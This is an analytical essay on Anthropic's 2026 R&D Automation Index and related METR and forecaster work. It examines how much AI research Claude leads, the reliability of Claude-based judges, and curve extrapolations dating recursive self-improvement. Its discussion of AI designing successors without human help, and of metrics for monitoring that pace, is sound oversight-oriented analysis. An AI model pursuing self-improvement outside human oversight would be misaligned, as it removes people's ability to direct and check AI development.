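# What Anthropic's 2026 R&D automation figures mean for forecasts of recursive self-improvement

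## Recursive self-improvement and how forecasters track it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with people contributing little or nothing. It would automate AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI models. People did all of this work for most of AI's history, but they now share it with AI. Much of the debate about RSI in 2026 concerned how much of the work AI had taken on and how much faster this made progress.

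Much of that debate was about Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the end point as an AI system that could design and develop its own successor without human help. The company wrote that it had not reached that point and that RSI was not inevitable, but that RSI could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. On 17 September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D.

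METR published separate evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), it runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. This is easy to confuse with the subject of the September figures, which describe who does the work at Anthropic.

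### What AI R&D involves

Anthropic sorts the work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing model training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

In both, some tasks leave far more to the worker's judgement than others. Anthropic illustrated this with an employee's career. A newcomer gets a defined task, such as fixing a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and picks the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says that by June 2026 Claude could find its own method for reaching an engineering goal, and could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still much weaker at choosing the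 goals. In research, forecasters call this kind of judgement "research taste", which means choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

AI R&D also needs computing power, or compute. Researchers use experiment compute to test their ideas and training compute to train the final model. Both still cost money even if an AI writes code for free.

### Share, uplift and pace

Arguments about automated AI research often conflate the share of the work that AI does, the labour uplift it gives, and the resulting pace of progress. AI could do a very high share of a company's research work with a modest uplift and almost no change in the pace of progress.

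Epoch AI, a research group, has proposed a scale for AI's share of the work, from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. At AL3 AI collaborates with people, and at AL4 it leads. AI's share depends on what work is counted, and AI can add work to the total. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic offered this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes add to AI's share of the work without putting the company four years ahead.

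Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the working speed of researchers and engineers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, prompted by Anthropic's statements about its model Claude Mythos Preview, defines a fourfold uplift precisely. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical staff who could magically do four hours of work in every hour. The speed-up would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had a fourfold uplift in this sense.

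AI's share of the work can differ greatly from the uplift it produces. Suppose coding fills half of an engineer's week and AI takes over all of it, instantly and without errors. The engineer can then do at most twice as much, because the other half of the job still takes as long as before. If AI takes over 90% of the week, the limit is ten times as much. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began producing so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

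The pace of progress is how fast model capability rises compared with an earlier period. It responds only weakly to uplift, for two reasons. First, if researchers suddenly think, read and type ten times faster, they still have the same number of chips to test their ideas on. Second, better algorithms are only one source of better models, because companies also keep buying more training compute. Forecasters combine the two sources into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Faster algorithmic progress does not make the training compute itself grow faster.

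Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on its Anthropic study, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI might have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress and keep it doubled for some months. She called the figure very uncertain, but it is less uncertain that researchers must speed up by more than overall progress does. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reasons the same way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that overall progress at 1.7 times the old pace is a much bigger change than employees who are 1.7 times as productive. So a measured rise in pace, if AI caused it, implies a large uplift in researchers' productivity, but we can't infer any particular pace from AI doing a large share of the work.

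To measure the pace of progress, forecasters need a scale that stays the same while models change. Single benchmarks work poorly because models soon get nearly perfect scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, which METR used in November. Forecasters also commonly use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. Anthropic cited horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The doubling time had shortened from seven months to about four. These scales measure what models can do but not why they improved, so if scores rise faster, forecasters still have to work out whether the cause was AI's help, more chips or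 more staff.

### The feedback loop and takeoff speed

Forecasters care about uplift because it can compound. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same capability with half the compute, they can train a stronger model on the chips they already own, and that model helps them find the next such method sooner. This is the software feedback loop, and it doesn't require more chips. It could in principle run much faster than a loop that depends on hardware, which would be limited by the time it takes to build factories and power stations. METR's summary of the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate.

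The loop speeds up only if each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round needs. That need keeps growing, because each improvement uses up an easy idea and the next one takes more work to find. Cotra points out that faster progress also exhausts the easy ideas faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. If a round adds too little capacity, progress slows until labs add more chips or people. Limited compute for experiments also slows progress, since automated researchers would have to wait for the same machines as human ones.

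Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding people at most tasks. The classic definition is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, but Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, considers both terms very slippery. She prefers to look at effects in the physical world. She asks how many years' worth of progress, at the average rate of the past 20 years, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI soon but think this number will stay low for a long time.

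A fast takeoff inside an AI company would not necessarily mean fast change everywhere else. Anthropic applied Amdahl's law here too, noting that more intelligence cannot speed up learning what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen sooner.

### The milestones that forecasters date

"Recursive self-improvement" is too vague a term to forecast a date for. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of a software feedback loop. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, which the authors then considered the single most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. The group now forecasts a series of milestones, and the first two are each defined by a choice that a company would make.

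The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that an Automated Coder (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be useful at that point, but losing them would hurt the company less than losing the AI.

The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone sets a higher standard and covers research as well as code. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is the closest to RSI because the company could then take people out of the research process.

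Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between SAR and TED-AI is one measure of takeoff speed.

No company will dismiss its engineers to test whether it has an Automated Coder, so forecasters extrapolate a measurable trend to the point where they think the milestone lies. The AI Futures Project initially used METR's time horizon. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, partly because nobody knew what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. Self-reported uplift also has weaknesses, as Anthropic's figures from that summer show.

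### What Anthropic had published by June 2026

*When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June, contained the fullest public data on AI R&D at Anthropic before the September index. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025, before the coding tool Claude Code came out. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

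In a March poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic again thought the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR also faulted the report for overlooking that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it fully.

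Other results came closer to research. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

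The most quoted evidence on judgement is a test of how well Claude chooses the next research step. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked them to propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

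Claude's 64% figure comes from moments that Anthropic deliberately picked because the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is reasonable evidence that the models were improving, but it does not show how their judgement compares with that of researchers in general.

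None of these figures measures the automation of research as a whole. The code figures cover engineering output, and the poll records what people believe about their own speed. The speed-up test had a fixed goal, and the next-step test looked at single decisions within projects a person had already chosen. All of them leave out the choice of what to work on, where Anthropic still saw a large gap between Claude and people.

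The importance of that gap is disputed. Anthropic addressed the objection that choosing the problems matters most, answering that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, it said, progress comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The company argued that even if Claude never acquired research taste, each person would steer far more work than before, and the gains would compound. It thought the most likely outcome was that AI development would become largely automated while people continued to set the direction and judge the results. Its account relied on staff descriptions of their work and on internal tests. It included no measurement of whether the models were improving faster because of Claude's help.

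After June the main documents in the debate appeared in this order:

- **17 September 2026:** Anthropic publishes its R&D Automation Index, a measure of how its own AI R&D work divides among Epoch AI's automation levels.
- **5 November:** METR publishes its assessment of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.
- **6 November:** Cotra sets out what METR's finding could mean for a software feedback loop.
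- **10 November:** Lifland and colleagues bring their forecasts forward, naming METR's report as the biggest single reason.
- **22 November:** Karthik Tadepalli replies with a case against superintelligence in 2027.

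## How Anthropic arrived at 26%

The figures Anthropic published in June each covered part of AI R&D. In September the company tried to measure all of it with its R&D Automation Index. The 26% is the share of the work at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale.

Anthropic released the index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Coordinating a slowdown requires measuring the pace of development, so the company explained its methods in enough detail for other labs to copy them. It said it wanted to minimise "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". The same publication covered how well people oversee Anthropic's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

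### The six automation levels

The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published three months before the index. They thought forecasters wanted to know how close AI was to doing AI research itself, but were extrapolating whatever was easiest to measure, such as compute or the length of benchmark tasks.

Economists who study automation usually start from a list of the tasks that make up a job. The standard American database lists tasks for about 1,000 jobs, but its entry for computer researchers is too broad to be useful here. Its first task, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. One group of tasks, for example,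 consists of monitoring training runs, catching problems and fixing them. Epoch AI then rated how far it thought current AI automated each task, from 0 to 5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| AL1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking something up or polishing a write-up | The whole task, much as before |
| AL2 | Assists, making parts of the task noticeably faster or better | Most of the work, and a review of everything |
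| AL3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| AL5 | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Anthropic illustrated the top three levels with the example of a broken data pipeline (software that moves and prepares data). At AL3, an engineer directs the repair. She might ask Claude to search the logs, use the results to find the fault herself, then ask Claude for a patch and install it. At AL4, she asks Claude to get the pipeline working again, and Claude finds the fault, then writes and tests the patch while she monitors the work and approves the result. At AL5, Claude handles the breakdown from start to finish, and she may not need to know that anything went wrong.

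Claude could write the same patch in all three cases. The levels differ in who decides what happens next, so Anthropic could not have got its 26% by counting the code Claude writes. Claude's share of code written had already passed 80% in May.

"Leads" also suggests much more than Epoch AI's definition requires. Wheatley described the move from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take AI research. Under the definition, Claude leads a task if it repairs a pipeline on request, even though it had no say in what the pipeline is for or whether to build it. The figure could therefore be 26% even if people set the company's entire research agenda.

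### From Slack messages to a percentage

Each week in July 2026, Anthropic randomly sampled 20% of its staff. A Claude agent read those employees' Slack messages and documents and extracted the tasks they had been working on, about 15,000 in all. The resulting list was based on what people were actually doing, whereas Epoch AI had compiled its list from published literature and brainstorming.

Anthropic then grouped the tasks into 542 categories, some broader than others. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, 378 of these were at the most detailed level. That is an average of about 40 sampled tasks per category at that level.

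Anthropic froze this list so that it could rate the same categories at different dates, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Because the basket is fixed, a change in its cost reflects prices rather than changes in what people buy. Likewise, a rise in the index should mean that Claude has taken on a larger role in the same kinds of work, not that the company has moved into work that suits Claude.

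For each category, a Claude research agent gathered evidence on how staff did the work and how much of it they left to Claude. A separate Claude judge read the evidence and assigned the category a level from AL0 to AL5.

Each category gets a single level, which can hide large differences between the tasks in it. Suppose Claude repairs most broken pipelines on request, but people take over whenever the fault is unusual. The judge could reasonably call that AL3 or AL4. Splitting the category would give a clear AL4 for routine faults and a clear AL3 for unusual ones. In its own list, Epoch AI split any task whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times.

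Turning hundreds of ratings into one percentage also requires deciding how much each category counts, which can matter as much as the ratings themselves. For example, a lab might do only two kinds of work. In one month it fixes 100 bugs, which take an hour each, and designs 10 experiments, which take 30 hours each. AI leads the bug fixing and people lead the design. If both categories count equally, AI leads 50% of the lab's work. If every task counts equally, it leads 91%, and if every hour counts equally, it leads 25%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Reading Anthropic's 26% as a share of working hours, or of the value of the research, therefore adds an assumption that the number alone doesn't support.

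Any figure for February has to be reconstructed, because the list of categories comes from July's work. The comparison therefore depends on whether February's records show Claude's role as clearly as July's do. It also starts from July's mix of tasks, so a project that employees had stopped working on by July would not appear in the sample.

### What the index found

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and about 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

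Therefore, between 64% and 74% of the work was at AL3, or collaboration, in which Claude did large parts of a task while a person made the decisions. Less than 10% was at AL2 or below. This fits Anthropic's June account of Claude as better at carrying out work than at choosing what to work on.

The 90% figure counts work at AL3 or above on the Epoch AI scale. It excludes AL2, labeled "assists", where AI speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly does. "Over 90% of the work is AI-assisted" is therefore a loose paraphrase. The share of work in which AI at least assists must be at least as high as the 90% figure, while the share in which it leads is far lower.

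The rise from under 1% to 26% may make a gradual change look sudden. A category counts towards the 26% only once the judge moves it from AL3 to AL4. Suppose that in February Claude could finish most pipeline repairs by itself but went wrong often enough that engineers had to direct each step. A modest gain in reliability might persuade them to hand over the whole job, which would move the category to AL4. If many categories were just short of AL4 in February, an ordinary improvement in the models could have moved a large number of them up within a few months. The jump would still reflect a real change in how engineers work, but it would exaggerate how much Claude had improved. Several forecasters later extended the curve into 2027.

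### Disagreement at the boundary

Anthropic tested the judge by comparing its ratings with those of employees. The ratings were identical 59% of the time and within one level of each other 97% of the time. Pairs of employees gave identical ratings only 35% of the time.

When individual ratings are noisy, a model's ratings can easily match people's ratings more often than people's ratings match each other. Suppose half of all employees would rate a category AL3, a quarter AL2 and a quarter AL4. A judge rating of AL3 will match a randomly chosen employee's rating 50% of the time, while the ratings of two randomly chosen employees will match only 37.5% of the time. So the result is decent evidence that the judge's ratings are close to the middle of staff opinion.

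The 35% agreement rate is more worrying as evidence about the scale itself. People who knew the work gave different levels in almost two-thirds of comparisons. Researchers at Epoch AI had warned that their ratings were "quite subjective". For example, if the engineer with the broken pipeline hands the job to Claude but interrupts twice to rule out a wrong theory, one rater could say she is directing the work closely (AL3) and another that she is correcting its course (AL4).

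The 97% figure provides almost no evidence that the judge can tell AL3 from AL4, the boundary on which the headline depends, because a judge that confuses the two is still within one level. A judge that ignored all the evidence and rated every category AL3 would be within one level of every employee who answered AL2, AL3 or AL4, and the share of work led by Claude would come out at 0%. If it rated every category AL4 instead, it would be within one level of everyone who answered AL3, AL4 or AL5, and the share would be 100%.

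Even so, the total could be about right if the judge rated some categories too high and others too low, and the errors cancelled out. Equal error rates wouldn't be enough, because the AL3 group is much bigger than the AL4 group. Suppose 65% of the work was rated AL3 and 26% AL4, and the judge was wrong about a fifth of each group. Then 13 points would move up and about 5 would move down, so Claude would really lead about 34% of the work. For the errors to cancel, the judge would have to be wrong about AL4 categories two and a half times as often as about AL3 categories.

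An outsider checking the 26% would therefore need to know how often the judge and staff disagreed at this boundary and in which direction, which an average over all six levels doesn't show.

The growth since February is more certain than the exact level. If the same judge rated both months and tended to mistake AL3 work for AL4, it should have inflated the February figure too, as long as a fair amount of work was at AL3 by then. The February figure was below 1%, which suggests that the judge did not assign AL4 too readily. The increase of more than 25 points is also large compared with the errors in the example above. Claude's leading role very probably expanded a great deal over those six months, even if the true figure for August was 20% or 35%.

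### Claude rating Claude

Claude did the work that the index measures, and it also listed the tasks, gathered the evidence and assigned the levels. Researchers have found several biases in AI judges. Google's guidance, as described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), lists a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of the options and too much weight on grammar and formatting. AI judges may also give higher scores to the output of related models.

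That last bias is the obvious concern, although it doesn't match this case exactly. Google's guidance is about judges that assess the quality of an output, whereas Anthropic's judge decides who did what. A more likely problem is that the judge relies on an account written by another Claude. If the research agent fluently describes everything Claude contributed but misses the meeting where two engineers settled the approach, the judge has no indication that anything is missing. The records could also understate Claude's role. An engineer who writes "fixed the pipeline" in Slack may have done little more than ask Claude to fix it.

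Using a separate Claude as the judge helps somewhat, since the agent that collects the evidence does not also deliver the verdict. But two copies of the same model, or two closely related models, are likely to share blind spots. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, because a panel of them has less varied perspectives than its size suggests. By the same reasoning, running the Claude judge a hundred times would test its consistency but provide little evidence of its accuracy.

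The comparison with staff ratings is therefore the most important check on the index, but those ratings are not a perfect standard either. METR criticized Anthropic's earlier staff survey partly because its questions were not fine-grained enough and because calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Rating the level of a category takes less guesswork than estimating how much faster AI makes you, because staff don't have to imagine what would have happened without AI. But they still have to sum up many different tasks in one number.

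### What a frozen list leaves out

A fixed list of tasks makes months comparable, but it goes out of date. This is a bigger problem for a list of AI R&D tasks than for a list of groceries, because AI changes which tasks exist. Engineers who used to write code may now spend much of the day checking agents' work, and next year they may do tasks that nobody did in July 2026.

If people move into new kinds of work that Claude does little of, the index will overstate Claude's share, because it will keep counting the old tasks that Claude has taken over and miss the new ones. If Claude takes on work that nobody used to do, like the 800 fixes in April, the index could understate its share. Epoch AI noted a similar problem with task lists based on human workflows. AI systems may not need to write a memo summarising the key takeaways, for instance, if they can communicate with each other in some other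 way. More fundamentally, future systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like human AI R&D, in which case Epoch AI wrote that such a list would "completely miss the action".

Statistical agencies deal with this by updating the basket from time to time and linking the new series to the old one. Anthropic could do the same, though each update would require new judgements about categories and weights.

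The index also depends on how much work staff delegate to Claude, not only on what Claude can do. Anthropic wrote that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of frontier development. For example, a company that agreed to slow down might require its engineers to direct work that they had been delegating. That work would then drop from AL4 to AL3 even though no model had become less capable. Likewise, the index could rise because managers told staff to delegate more.

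### Outside checks and later measurements

Anthropic produced the index from its own records, with its own models, and tested it against its own employees. It plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations on site, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says the evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, including this index.

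Unlike outsiders, evaluators with that kind of access could rate a random set of categories without seeing the judge's answers, read the Slack messages behind a disputed rating, or have another company's model do the judging. They could also recalculate the total under different weights, which would show how much the 26% depends on the weights chosen.

Access of this kind does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. When METR studied the pace of progress at Anthropic that autumn, the company could redact non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR was still free to disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions. Embedded evaluators might well end up in the same position with the index, able to vouch for the number but not to publish the evidence behind it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post on the blog astrangeattractor,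 suggests that some metrics may be sensitive enough to share only with governments or auditors.

The same post argues that no single metric tracks the automation of AI R&D perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. It mentions records of how researchers spend their time, and the share of R&D spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If Claude really had taken over running a quarter of the work, researchers' time records should differ from February's.

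In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) added a quite different measure, Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had released OpenAI's loss curve the month before. Pachocki proposed that labs set limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models.

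Kaplan presented loss as a possible way to help avoid RSI without human oversight, but listed drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Its advantage over the automation index is that it comes directly from training, with no judge needed to interpret Slack messages. But loss describes the model and not the people or agents who built it, so a lab where AI led all the research could train a model with the same loss as a lab where AI led none. Loss also doesn't cover the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn the skills an automated researcher needs most, such as writing code and solving science problems.

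### OpenAI's automated research intern

Eleven days before Anthropic released its index, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would work under human supervision.

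OpenAI also reported that, over the year, its researchers had come to use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that their usage was growing faster than that of other teams at the company. The researchers contributed code faster and ran more experiments, while the agents took on more complex tasks and succeeded more often. The company thought the tools were meaningfully accelerating research but did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these metrics, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

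The two labs give broadly similar accounts, in which AI carries out substantial pieces of research work while people decide what is worth doing. Their figures don't show which lab is ahead, because OpenAI announced that a system had passed a threshold of ability, while Anthropic estimated how much of its work Claude leads. Ability doesn't determine the share of work, since a lab could give an excellent AI research intern 5% of its work or 50%.

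"Research intern" also does not correspond to a level on the Epoch AI scale. The same system looks like AL4 if a researcher hands it a well-defined three-day task and approves the result at the end, but it is AL3 if she checks in every hour and decides each next step. Placing the intern on the scale would require knowing how OpenAI's staff use it.

A percentage from OpenAI would be comparable to Anthropic's only if it used the same list of tasks, the same weights, and judges who drew the line between AL3 and AL4 in the same place. Epoch AI had hoped that its list would give labs a common vocabulary. Anthropic adopted the levels but built its own categories from its own staff's work, so a second lab that followed the same method would end up with different categories. The most direct comparison would be to have one judge rate both companies on one list, which would require both companies to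 give the judge access.

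## Forecasts made by extending Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year, and some forecasters extended that rise into 2027. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, did so in a short post in early November. His extrapolation had Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with "plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Todd credited the X user @luc_feron and added that the dates agreed with those from other methods.

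On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published a similar calculation as one of several methods in the AI Futures Project's update. In the section "Extrapolating Anthropic automation levels", they extended the shares of R&D tasks at various automation levels and got a date of late 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

The two results agree, but both come from the same graph, so the second adds little evidence to the first. Forecasts also moved that month mainly for reasons other than the graph. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest single influence on theirs. Mowshowitz thought readers could have reached a similar result from the automation graph, which had been public since September.

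### Matching a milestone to the index

To turn the index into a date, a forecaster has to choose a curve and decide which point on it counts as the milestone. Todd's phrases allow several choices. "Claude leading internal research" could mean that more than half of the work is at AL4, or nearly all of it. "Near full automation" could mean an AL4 share close to 100%, or most work at AL5, where no human is in the loop.

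AL5 is hard to forecast from this graph because its share was still zero in August, and extending a row of zeros gives zero whether the forecaster assumes a straight line or repeated doubling. To get a date for AL5, she has to take its growth rate from somewhere else. She might assume AL5 will follow AL4's path some months later, but then her forecast depends on the delay she picks.

SAR does not correspond neatly to any level either. It compares AI researchers working alone with the world's best human researchers working without AI, whereas the index describes people and Claude working together. Suppose Claude, working alone, could run experiments ten times as fast as the best human team, but chose them so badly that it learned only a fifth as much from each. It would still learn twice as fast as the team, and a lab would prefer it. If it learned only a twentieth as much from each experiment,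 it would learn half as fast as the team, and the lab would keep the people. The index could be the same in both cases, as long as people choose the experiments at Anthropic.

So SAR could arrive well before the index reaches 100%, if Claude would do the remaining tasks acceptably but staff still prefer to direct them. It could also arrive well after that, if Claude leads every task when asked but would choose poor goals by itself.

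### Three curves through the same two points

To illustrate the choice of curve, suppose Claude led exactly 1% of the work in mid-February 2026 and 26% in mid-August. This example is not a reconstruction of either forecast.

A straight line through these data points rises 25 percentage points in six months, or about 4.17 a month. At that rate, the remaining 74 points would take about 17.8 months, so the line would reach 100% in early February 2028.

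If the doubling time is constant, a 26-fold increase in the share over six months is about 4.7 doublings, or one every 1.3 months. Going from 26% to 100% would take another 1.94 doublings, or two and a half months, so Claude would lead everything by around the start of November 2026.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling, here 100%. The easiest way to calculate it is with odds, meaning the share that Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't. The odds were 1/99, or about 0.01, in February and 26/74, or about 0.35, in August. They grew about 35-fold in six months, which is a factor of about 1.81 a month, and on a logistic curve that monthly factor stays the same. The share passes 50% when the odds reach 1, and 90% when they reach 9:

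- 50%: ln(1 ÷ 0.351) ÷ ln(1.81) ≈ 1.8 months after mid-August, or early October 2026
- 90%: ln(9 ÷ 0.351) ÷ ln(1.81) ≈ 5.5 months after mid-August, or the end of January 2027

The curve passes 99% around the start of June 2027 but never quite reaches 100%.

Anthropic reported only that the February share was below 1%, so the last column of the table repeats the calculation with 0.5%.

| Curve | 50% | 90% | 100% | 90% if February was 0.5% |
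|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | Late September 2026 | Late October 2026 | Start of November 2026 | Mid-October 2026 |
| Logistic | Early October 2026 | End of January 2027 | Never | Start of January 2027 |
| Straight line | Early February 2027 | Late November 2027 | Early February 2028 | Mid-November 2027 |

Halving the February value moves the 90% date by about four weeks at most, while changing the curve moves it by 13 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve, and the two readings are not enough to show which curve is right.

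The forecast dates depend more on the August value than on the February one, especially for the straight line. If Claude really led 35% of the work in August, the line reaches 100% at the end of July 2027. If it led 20%, the line takes until September 2028. The logistic curve's 90% date varies less, from late December 2026 to early March 2027.

Very different assumptions can also produce Todd's dates. The straight line puts Claude in the lead on about 70% of the work by the end of June 2027 and 95% by the end of December. That fits his forecast if "leading" means leading most of the work and "near full automation" means almost all of it is at AL4. The logistic curve also fits, with Claude leading 99% of the work by June and, if AL5 follows AL4 six months later, nearly all the work having no human in the loop by December. People still approve the results at the end of 2027 in the first scenario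 but have almost nothing left to do in the second.

### Which shape is most plausible?

A constant doubling time cannot last, because a share of 60% cannot double. It also implausibly implies that Claude would have been leading all of Anthropic's AI R&D by early November, when Todd still expected it to take the lead the following year.

The choice between the other two curves, the S-curve and the straight line, depends on how the difficulty of tasks varies. A category moves to AL4 roughly when Claude becomes reliable enough for staff to hand over the whole job. If Claude improves steadily and most categories are of medium difficulty, with a few easy and a few very hard, then few will move at first, then many in quick succession, then few again, and the share will follow an S-curve. If difficulty is instead spread evenly, about the same number will move each month, and the share will follow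 a straight line.

The S-shape seems more natural for a share that starts near zero and cannot exceed 100%. But the logistic curve is only one kind of S-shape, and it assumes that the second half of the rise mirrors the first. That assumption may not hold for AI research, because the hardest tasks could take years longer to automate than the easiest ones did.

New readings would soon distinguish between these curves. For mid-December 2026, the straight line gives 43% and the logistic curve 79%, a gap wide enough to show up even if the judge that assigns the levels is off by several points. But a reading near 43% would not confirm that the line will continue to 100%, because an S-curve with a lower ceiling could pass through the same value.

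Six months is also a short time to observe a trend. Anthropic's staff used only a few new Claude models in that time, and each may have shifted many tasks at once. If one model caused most of the rise, the share could stay flat until the next big improvement, and a smooth curve through the data would give the wrong rate. Measuring the index weekly would not solve this, because the data would still cover only a few models.

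Mowshowitz wrote that someone looking only at public models could similarly argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress didn't otherwise change. He thought the data on Anthropic's internal models ruled that out. But those data are about capability, and staff could still have changed how they delegate work in a few large steps.

### The hardest tasks may come last

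The logistic curve above assumes that Claude will eventually lead almost all of the work. But people might keep the lead on 20% of it indefinitely, because Claude does that part badly or because the company wants a person to do it. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 80% can pass through the same two points. It never reaches 90%, whereas the curve with a ceiling of 100% gets there in January 2027. For mid-May, halfway between the two points, the 80% curve gives 5.8% and the 100% curve gives 5.6%, a difference that no realistic survey could detect.

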